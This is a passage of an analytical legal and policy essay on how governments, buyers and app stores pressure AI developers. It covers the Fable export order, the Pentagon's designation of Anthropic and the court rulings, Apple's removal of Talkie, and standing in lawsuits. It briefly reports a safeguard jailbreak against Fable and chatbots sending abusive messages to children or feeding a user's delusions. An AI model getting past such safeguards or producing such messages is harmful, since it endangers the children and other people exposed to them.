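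Bloomberg had published the letter by the time Harvard Law Review ran *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The essay points out that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention individual answers. The department therefore seems to need the argument that letting someone use a model "releases" the model to them. The essay gives several reasons to doubt that argument: users never see the weights or the code, the bureau stated in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

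The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. The essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that it can run. Showing a foreigner object code in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes, with a lot of work, recover the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers should not count as a release just because someone could use them for distillation.

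This comparison helps foreigners in the United States more than users abroad, since sending object code to another country can still be an export. But a model's weights aren't sent abroad when someone in Paris asks it a question, so the department would still have to explain what Anthropic sent.

The two legal provisions that Lutnick cited also raise problems. One concerns exports that might help military intelligence services in a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, yet the ban also covered Canadians and Danes. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. This fits a worldwide order better, but the statute also calls for consultation between agencies and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, four members of Congress (2026) asked Lutnick whether his department had taken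 these steps and, if not, what allowed it to skip them.

In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not cover such use. This is suggestive evidence, but legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt about what existing law covers.

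Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable withdrawn from everyone and used export law because they knew a ban on foreigners would have that effect. The reported phone calls fit this account, since officials asked Anthropic to fix the model or pull it, not to screen out foreigners. If it is right, officials used a power over exports to stop Americans from using a product at home, which export law does not authorise. So the order had a reasonable legal basis for keeping the weights from foreigners, but a weak one for cutting off customers.

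### An urgent danger or a minor flaw

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's case the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he said that a trusted partner had got past the safeguards separating Fable from Mythos's full abilities. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Others in the White House called it a last resort after hours of requests to the company.

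Officials already had reason to be uneasy. Anthropic had offered Mythos to about 50 organisations beyond a list the government had approved, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Semafor also reported that officials suspected a China-linked group was already using the technique Amazon had found. Nobody has published evidence for this, and Anthropic said officials never raised it with the company.

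Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem. The demonstration the company had reviewed revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. The company doubted that any developer could make its safeguards perfect, so it argued that withdrawing models over such weaknesses would stop nearly all new releases. It later tested whether eight other models, including weaker models of its own, could produce the single working attack in Amazon's report, and all eight could.

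Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people who defend computer systems ask every day. That weekend, more than 80 security specialists signed an open letter about the order, arguing that other models already had comparable abilities, the Miami Herald reported.

The two sides' accounts can both be true, because Anthropic may have refused to withdraw a model over a flaw that really was minor. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, says otherwise in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. The published evidence favours Anthropic on the size of the flaw, though most of it comes from the company itself or from people it briefed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the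 risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global. The government has not published that evaluation.

The government's best argument is that the flaws Amazon found, even if minor, might have been a sign of larger ones. Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, so only the safeguards kept the public from Mythos's full abilities. That was a reason for a temporary withdrawal while officials investigated. But Anthropic, government testers and outside firms had spent thousands of hours looking for flaws in the safeguards before the release, and Axios' source said the government had not objected to the launch.

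The new classifier eventually resolved the matter, so a milder measure was available. But nobody could be expected to train and test a classifier in 90 minutes, so the demand to fix the model or withdraw it by mid-afternoon was in effect a demand to withdraw it. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have prevented the order by offering to pause Fable for a few days while it worked on the fix.

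Withdrawing the models also harmed security. Defenders abroad lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, and the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, warns that strict controls push foreign buyers towards other countries' technology. He does not think loose controls are safe either, and doubts that any technical fix will be permanent.

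### How fair the procedure was

The order did badly on the first procedural test set out earlier, published standards, because the government had not said in advance what would make a model too dangerous to supply. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards the government might have used. It could restrict a model only if the model gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere, or it could restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a good defence under the first standard but nearly irrelevant under the second.

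Either standard is defensible, since the first avoids pointless restrictions and the second lets a government act before an ability has spread everywhere. But a developer needs to know which one applies before it releases a model. An official told Axios afterwards that anything at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, but developers still had to guess where that level was.

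Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, and Anthropic said that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. Officials had good reason to keep the details of the technique from the public, but little reason to keep them from Anthropic, because Amazon had already told the company about them. If officials had separate intelligence about a Chinese group, they could have shown it to members of Congress in private. The four members who wrote to Lutnick offered to attend a classified meeting.

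Whether the administration treated companies equally is harder to judge. Only Anthropic received an order, although weaker models from other companies could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable do. The administration said this was because no other model matched Mythos overall. Krikorian cites a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had models attempt a simulated cyberattack ten times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded twice, and Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos, succeeded three times. Ten attempts are too few to tell those two models apart, and the result is weak evidence about Mythos 5.

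Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners at first, which suggests that Anthropic was not its only concern. This was only a request, though, whereas the government had threatened Anthropic with prosecution. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. This does not prove officials acted out of spite, but it made a public explanation more important.

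Amodei argued Anthropic's case on several calls that Friday, and technical talks began within days. If the danger was as urgent as officials believed, that sequence was reasonable. Customers had no similar chance to be heard. British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable, according to the MP Al Carns, and nobody asked them how losing it would affect them.

The government offered no independent review. Lutnick imposed the restriction, decided when the safeguards were good enough, and chose who could use the models in the meantime. The members of Congress had to ask him who would decide whether to restore the models, and by what criteria. The courts could offer only limited review, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the department's decisions from ordinary judicial review. A challenger would probably have to show that the department had exceeded its powers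 or violated the Constitution.

Urgency could excuse some of these failures for a weekend but not for eighteen days, since giving written reasons or appointing someone to review the order would not have made anyone less safe. Anthropic said publicly that the order was wrong but obeyed it while trying to get it lifted, which was sensible under most theories of authority.

### The customer that sued

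Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Anthropic was negotiating with the officials who could restore its models and had recently filed to sell shares to the public, so it had reasons to avoid a second fight with the government.

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It filed its complaint in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion relied on Anthropic's models and had some Canadian developers working from Canada. The company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to cancel the order and to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the order while the case continued.

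MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable. That right was against Anthropic and did not oblige the government to let the company provide the model. The contract did help show that Legion had lost something, which matters for legal standing. To win, however, Legion had to show that the order was unlawful. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under export and emergency law and had broken the rules of administrative procedure.

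The claim that Legion faced existential harm was probably overstated, since Fable had been on sale for only three days when the order arrived and Anthropic's other models were still available. But Legion could still have a serious complaint about how it lost the service, even if the loss did not threaten its survival.

The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, before the court had ruled. Legion then dropped the case, as its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane, recounts in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The judge no longer had an order to cancel. American courts occasionally decide a dispute that has already ended if it is likely to affect the same party again and would always end too soon for a ruling. Legion could have tried that argument, but it had its model back and would have had to keep paying lawyers. Whether using a model counts as an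 export therefore remains undecided, and the government could end another case the same way by lifting an order before the judge rules.

### A voluntary review and a power to block

Lutnick's letter was much stricter than the executive order President Trump had issued ten days earlier, on 2 June. That order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of the most capable models. Government experts would develop classified tests of how well models carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

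The executive order states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a licensing requirement. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the order as ruling out mandatory licensing, which is broader than its wording. Another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched, so Lutnick could use export law without breaching the order, although developers who had read it would hardly have expected a licence requirement ten days later.

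On 10 June, two days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay proposing a stronger government power than the president wanted: the ability to "block or deter" the release of a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out the details. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations whose developers earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. They would address biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of AI research. Companies that broke them would face fines tied to worldwide revenue.

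| | Lutnick's order | Voluntary review | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Existing export law | Executive order | New legislation |
| Who assesses the risk | The government, in an unpublished evaluation | The National Security Agency, using classified tests | Independent evaluators, with the government deciding what follows |
| Can the government stop a release? | Yes, formally only for foreigners | No | Yes |
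| Protection for the developer | None stated in the letter | It can decline to take part | Limits on favouritism and arbitrary decisions |

Some critics felt that Anthropic had got what it asked for. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" for the order, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. But Amodei had asked for outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. The June order provided neither, so he could object to it without contradicting himself.

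A more serious suspicion is that Anthropic wants rules that favor itself. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that rivals would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. The size thresholds would partly address this concern by exempting small competitors. A growing company would still face new costs as it crossed the thresholds, and Congress should not let one developer write the details.

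Since the June order, a developer that declines a voluntary review has also had to consider whether a letter like Lutnick's will follow. Mondaq's law firm article *License To Model* (2026) describes a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

The administration still had not published the framework in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). The public could not tell which models the framework covered or whether participating developers could still share their models with foreign governments.

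Congress has been considering whether to replace these arrangements with a statute. Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September. Restrepo (2026) thinks the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing the most advanced models (*The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Another bill, the American AI Security Act, followed on 18 September and would make some requirements mandatory.

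The Atlantic Council favours legislation because a later president can undo executive measures as easily as this one made them. The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of the doubt about whether export law applies to a foreigner's use of a model. But extending export law alone could make a letter like the one Anthropic received lawful without requiring the government to publish a standard, give reasons or allow appeals.

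## Pressure from buyers, distributors and officials without an order

A hospital chain that pays for the chatbot in the drain case could write to the developer, "Fix this advice by Friday or we will switch to your competitor." An app store could stop offering the chatbot. An official could say, without ordering anything, that her agency is considering an investigation. In Darwall's terms, all three are goading the developer, which may well give in even though it has no duty to.

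Buyers rarely need to justify leaving, and the hospital chain has no duty to keep buying. If it switches to stop its staff relying on dangerous advice, it would do so even if the developer never learned why. But if it also threatens to drop its laundry and catering firms unless they cancel their own subscriptions, that doesn't make its patients any safer. The chain is then penalising the developer, and perhaps warning other developers.

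Private buyers can often penalise a company too, within the limits of competition law, as consumer boycotts openly do. A government has less freedom to do this because it holds powers that ordinary customers lack, and the US Constitution forbids it from punishing people for what they say. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was largely about whether the department had acted as a customer.

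### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts a mostly undisputed history. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, in March 2025. That July it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's usage policy for the department permitted many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits were only contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

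In the autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

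This was ordinary bargaining until 24 February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline of 5 pm on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies that national defence needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable.

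Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to do its accounts. The department would keep using Claude for up to six months.

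On 4 March Anthropic received formal notices designating it a supply chain risk under two laws. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges under one of the laws go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains. Its challenge to the other designation, and to Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. According to Lawfare, no other American company was known to have received such a designation under either law.

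| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Section 4713, from a 2018 supply chain security act |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" may sabotage, maliciously alter or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does Anthropic fit? | No, it openly insisted on contract terms | Yes, it trains Claude to refuse some tasks |
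| Did officials punish speech? | Yes | No, they acted over a contract term |
| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first? | Yes, because nothing was urgent | No, a later one was enough |
| Had officials ruled out milder measures? | No, they only asserted that none would work | Yes, a clean break was reasonable |

Lin noted that Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement. The only written analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Because of these statements, the government had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found that it had not shown this, partly because the department had praised Claude and given Anthropic a high security clearance while both restrictions were in force.

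Michael also warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic gave evidence, which was not rebutted, that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it. To change the model's behaviour, the company would have to train a new model, and the department would test it before using it. The government's lawyers eventually stopped defending Michael's claim.

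American courts give the government more latitude over speech when it manages its own contracts than when it governs. Lin decided that the government had gone well beyond managing contracts, because it had barred Anthropic from every agency and told private companies not to deal with it in business unrelated to defence. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to those companies. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier. Neither of Anthropic's lawsuits sought to make the government buy from it, according to WPXI's *Appeals court judges appear to be divided over Pentagon's legal dispute*.

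The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned for the majority that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude's design, in the plain sense of the word, by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Katsas had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

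The majority also cited cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that Anthropic had since resolved them. In the best-documented case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which has more restrictions than Claude Gov. Military users still have good reason to worry about unexpected refusals. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down and causing an operation to fail.

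On speech, the majority reasoned that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety for years and acted only when the company refused a contract term. But the department had also long tolerated the two restrictions. The new demand and the public quarrel came within months of each other, so the timing does not establish which one led the officials to act. Michael's complaint about the press is better evidence, and it supports Lin's conclusion.

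The courts were judging somewhat different conduct, however. The D.C. Circuit considered only Anthropic's exclusion from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department. A buyer with no grudge might impose that exclusion because it could not get a term it considered essential. That reason does much less to explain why a boot maker should stop using Claude for its accounts.

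The two courts also disagreed about the hearing. Lawfare notes that the 2018 law normally gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond. Hegseth skipped this step by declaring an urgent national security interest, and the majority accepted that the department needed to act quickly. Yet the department allowed 180 days for removing Claude. A large organisation needs time to replace its software, but the department could have heard Anthropic during the first 30 of those days.

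Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts like those in the terms before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Lawyers often read lists this way, so a sign banning "knives, guns and other objects" from a courtroom would not cover handkerchiefs. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. The National Law Review adds that a software company might qualify for designation merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

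Her objection is especially strong for AI, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests and so would fall under the majority's definition. The secretary must still find that excluding a company is necessary for national security, but the majority deferred heavily to him on that point too.

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon drop Claude and keep it out of work done for the department, but not ban it across the government or from contractors' other business. An ordinary customer could demand much the same of its suppliers, though it could not attach an official label. The majority thought that ending the contract over the same security concerns would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much. Some contractors may still stop using Claude altogether if they find that easier than proving that nobody used it on a defence contract.

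Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, complaining that the panel had turned a law aimed at "hostile foreign actors" against every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. In the other case, the government's appeal against Lin's first injunction in March was on hold in August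 while the parties waited for the D.C. Circuit.

### Whether a supplier may refuse an elected government

The courts settled which statutes Hegseth could use, but people who accept both rulings can still disagree about who was in the right. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" of military AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company supplying something the military depends on while keeping control over lawful uses of it.

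This argument is serious because voters choose the president and Congress, and Congress writes the surveillance laws, whereas nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier of an essential technology attached its own policy on war, suppliers would together decide much of what the armed forces could do. Michael also says that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to phone for permission in real time whenever it wanted an exception. That arrangement would come close to a veto over particular operations. But according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Amodei accepts that the military makes operational decisions and says that the two exceptions concern only broad areas of use.

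On the other side, declining to sell something is different from governing. The usage policy bound the department only because the department had accepted it, and the department could buy elsewhere when it no longer wanted those terms. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic's refusal did not change the law on autonomous weapons, just as a doctor who refuses to assist at executions does not abolish the death penalty.

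If surveillance law is out of date, Congress should fix it. But Anthropic was setting contractual limits only for its own product, and people generally may refuse to help with something they think is wrong, even when it is legal. The department also had reason to listen when Anthropic said that Claude isn't reliable enough for lethal decisions, though it didn't have to agree.

The more a buyer depends on a supplier, the less free the supplier is to refuse. If Anthropic were the only company able to provide such a model, or if it withdrew Claude mid-operation, the people relying on it could fairly complain. Like the clinic that runs its appointments through a model, they would be owed honest warnings and time to switch. In this case, the department had alternatives and Anthropic offered to help with the move.

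If a government cannot do without a product, its legislature can pass a law requiring companies to supply it, with payment and court review. The Defense Production Act might already allow this, though it is unclear whether officials could use it to remove a product's safety limits. By either route, the government would at least be openly claiming that the country needs the product. So the department and Anthropic were each free to reject the other's terms, but that doesn't justify punishing the company after negotiations fail.

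### Persuasion and coercion

Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline and named the consequences, but officials are often vaguer. In the 1950s, a Rhode Island commission with no power to punish anyone sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered objectionable and thanked him in advance for his cooperation. A police officer would then visit to ask what he had done about the listed books. He stopped selling them. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship.

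The leading modern case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in Florida, Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, publicly urged banks and insurers to consider the risks of doing business with gun groups. The National Rifle Association alleged that she had also privately offered to go easy on the insurance market Lloyd's over unrelated breaches of insurance law if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use threats of official action to suppress its views.

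To tell the two apart, the Court looked at the official's wording and tone, whether she had regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive. Lin relied on the case when she rejected the government's argument that a dispute about business dealings could not involve protected speech. The association won on the principle, but an appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages.

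*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the same year, shows how hard it can be to get a court to rule on such a claim. Two states and five social media users sued federal officials for pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court held that they lacked legal standing to seek an injunction. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had started before much of the pressure, so the users could not show that the officials had caused particular removals or were likely to cause more. The Court did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms. The three dissenters thought that at least one user had standing and a strong case.

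The White House's June request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners is hard to place on either side of that line. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* attributes the request to the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI replied that it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", which suggests it was willing to accept the limit temporarily.

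Nobody has reported a threat, so the wording and the lack of stated consequences favour treating this as persuasion. The other two factors weigh against that. The government had regulatory power over OpenAI, and it had just used an export-control order to take a competitor's best models offline. An executive who got such a call that month could easily have inferred the possible consequences without being told.

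OpenAI would still have had trouble winning under *Vullo*. That case protects people from officials who want to suppress their views, and the White House seems to have objected to what GPT-5.6 could do, not to any opinions it might express. The stronger complaint would have been that officials were using the prospect of an order to get something they had no legal power to require. If the government could lawfully have restricted GPT-5.6, asking first was a courtesy, but the scope of export law is so uncertain that OpenAI could not easily tell whether the government had that power.

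A start-up that lost early access to GPT-5.6 would have been in a worse position. Like the users in *Murthy*, it would have had to prove that the government caused its loss, which is harder because developers sometimes restrict powerful models on their own initiative, as Anthropic did with Mythos. It would also have had no written order to challenge. Officials could remove much of the difficulty by putting such requests in writing, publishing them once it is safe, and stating that a company may refuse without penalty.

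### When an app store removes a chatbot

Apple did not need a statute to remove Talkie, an app in which people chat with AI-generated characters, often romantically. On 25 November 2026, ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published an investigation which found that the characters had sent sexually inappropriate and abusive messages to children. Apple removed the app from its store worldwide within two days (Singh, 2026, *Apple removes Chinese AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns*). Talkie was rated 18+, but users gave their own ages and the app did little to check them.

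Apple's authority here comes from the contract developers accept to sell through the App Store, which lets Apple stop distributing their apps. The contract doesn't let Apple make MiniMax, the Shanghai company behind Talkie, retrain its model or shut it down, and Apple doesn't control Talkie's website. Removing an app from the store doesn't normally delete it from phones that already have it, so children already using Talkie may have gained little protection until MiniMax changed the product.

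Even so, MiniMax had a strong reason to change the app. Talkie had about 11 million monthly users in October across the app and the website. Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, together brought in more than 60% of the company's income in 2024. Losing new iPhone customers everywhere could cost MiniMax more than many fines, and Apple could impose that loss without the investigation and hearing that a regulator would normally need.

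The speed is easy to defend in this case because the reported harm to children was serious, and Apple can restore the app if MiniMax introduces proper age checks or the reports turn out to be wrong. Apple was also deciding whether it would keep distributing the app, and it needed no mandate from voters for that, just as a shopkeeper needs none to stop selling a toy that is hurting children.

The comparison with a shopkeeper is imperfect because a shop's customers can go to another shop, whereas in most countries the App Store is the only ordinary way to install an app on an iPhone. Apple's refusal therefore works much like a ban for iPhone owners. Apple's removal of Talkie also reached further than a withdrawal by the European Commission would, because it affected adults in every country at once. Those adults cannot vote Apple's managers out.

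China had already regulated part of the problem in July, when it barred companion apps within the country, including Xingye, from offering minors intimate relationships. Elsewhere, Apple's decision filled a gap left by many legislatures, but it settled only one case. Apple should treat rival companion apps with equally weak age checks the same way. If it acts only after embarrassing press reports, children's safety will depend on which apps journalists investigate.

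A company with this much control over what people can install should therefore meet some of the same procedural tests as a regulator. It should publish its standard for companion apps and let developers appeal to someone other than the original reviewer. It should also tell the developer what would get the app restored, and disclose any removal that a government requested. An official who cannot lawfully ban a chatbot may find it easier to call the app store than the developer, just as the Rhode Island commission wrote to the distributor instead of the publishers, though nothing suggests that officials were behind the Talkie decision.

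## Lawsuits by injured people and state attorneys general

Apple could drop Talkie from its own store, but a parent whose child received the abusive messages would have to go to court. A US federal court would decide whether the parent had legal standing before considering what MiniMax had done wrong.

### The federal test of standing

The US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". Under the Supreme Court's interpretation, a person can sue only if they have a concrete, personal injury that is actual or imminent, the defendant's conduct caused it, and a ruling in their favour is likely to remedy it. They must meet these requirements separately for each remedy, so someone may be able to ask for money but not for a change to the product.

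*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied the test to a risk of harm. The credit agency TransUnion had compared people's first and last names, and nothing else, with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It then put a warning on thousands of people's files that they might be on the list. TransUnion sent the files of 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Supreme Court held that these people had suffered a harm much like defamation and could claim damages. Another 6,332 people had the same kind of warning on file, but TransUnion had not sent it to any business. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the risk of TransUnion doing so did not by itself give them standing to claim damages. It compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely.

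The Court accepted that a person at risk may seek an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it) if the harm is sufficiently imminent and substantial. It makes sense to treat damages differently, since they pay for harm that has already happened, while an injunction is useful only beforehand. In the drain case, the neighbour could claim damages for her time in hospital. A tenant upstairs who was not exposed to the gas could not claim damages, but she might get an injunction if another resident was about to follow the same advice.

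Most of the important suits against AI developers are in state courts, which have their own rules on standing. These rules are often more lenient than those of federal courts.

### A bereaved parent, an author and a worried citizen

The death of a child is clearly a concrete injury. To have standing, a parent only has to connect it plausibly to the developer, and most of the argument comes later. Families of people shot at Florida State University in 2025 are suing OpenAI because the accused gunman had used ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that a chatbot isn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not legally a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A court could accept both points and still find that the families have standing. The families amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss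 the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

A parent who wants the model changed has a harder case. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had choked a man during a traffic stop. The Supreme Court let him seek damages but not an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. By the same reasoning, a bereaved parent could seek compensation in federal court, but to demand a safer chatbot the parent would need something more, such as another child who uses it. The neighbour's moral demand to end the danger likewise rests on her continuing exposure to it.

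A case from April shows the sort of risk that can justify an order. A woman sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. He had just left a mental health facility. Her lawyers' *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) asked the court to keep him off OpenAI's products and to make the company check whether he had opened new accounts. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). She could name the person she feared and explain why the danger was immediate, and the order affected no other user.

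An author's standing depends on which wrong they allege. The news publishers in *Raw Story v. OpenAI* alleged that OpenAI had removed details such as authors' names and copyright notices from their articles before using them for training. They did not sue over the copying itself. Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media Inc v OpenAI Inc* (2024) explains that the judge found no concrete injury because the publishers had not shown that the removal harmed them. JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets’ copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024) reports that they could not get an injunction either, because they had not shown a "substantial risk" of ChatGPT reproducing their articles word for word, given how much other text OpenAI had used.

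The judge thought their real grievance was that OpenAI had not paid them. An author who sues over the copying itself is in a stronger position, because courts have long treated unauthorised copying as an injury to property. The remaining questions are whether copyright law permits the training and, if not, what should happen to the model.

People who sue a developer for using their data without permission can lose for the same reason Raw Story did. In July a federal judge dismissed a suit by Google users who said the company had switched on its Gemini AI without their consent. According to Mealey's *AI Privacy Suit Against Google Dismissed For Lack Of Alleged Specific Harm* (2026), the users had not shown an injury, but the judge let them try again.

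Citizens who fear a catastrophe have the weakest position. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii who campaigns for AI safety, asked a federal court in 2025 to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted comprehensive safety measures. In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, Hunt describes two years of failed attempts to get state legislators to act and says OpenAI had itself called for the measures.

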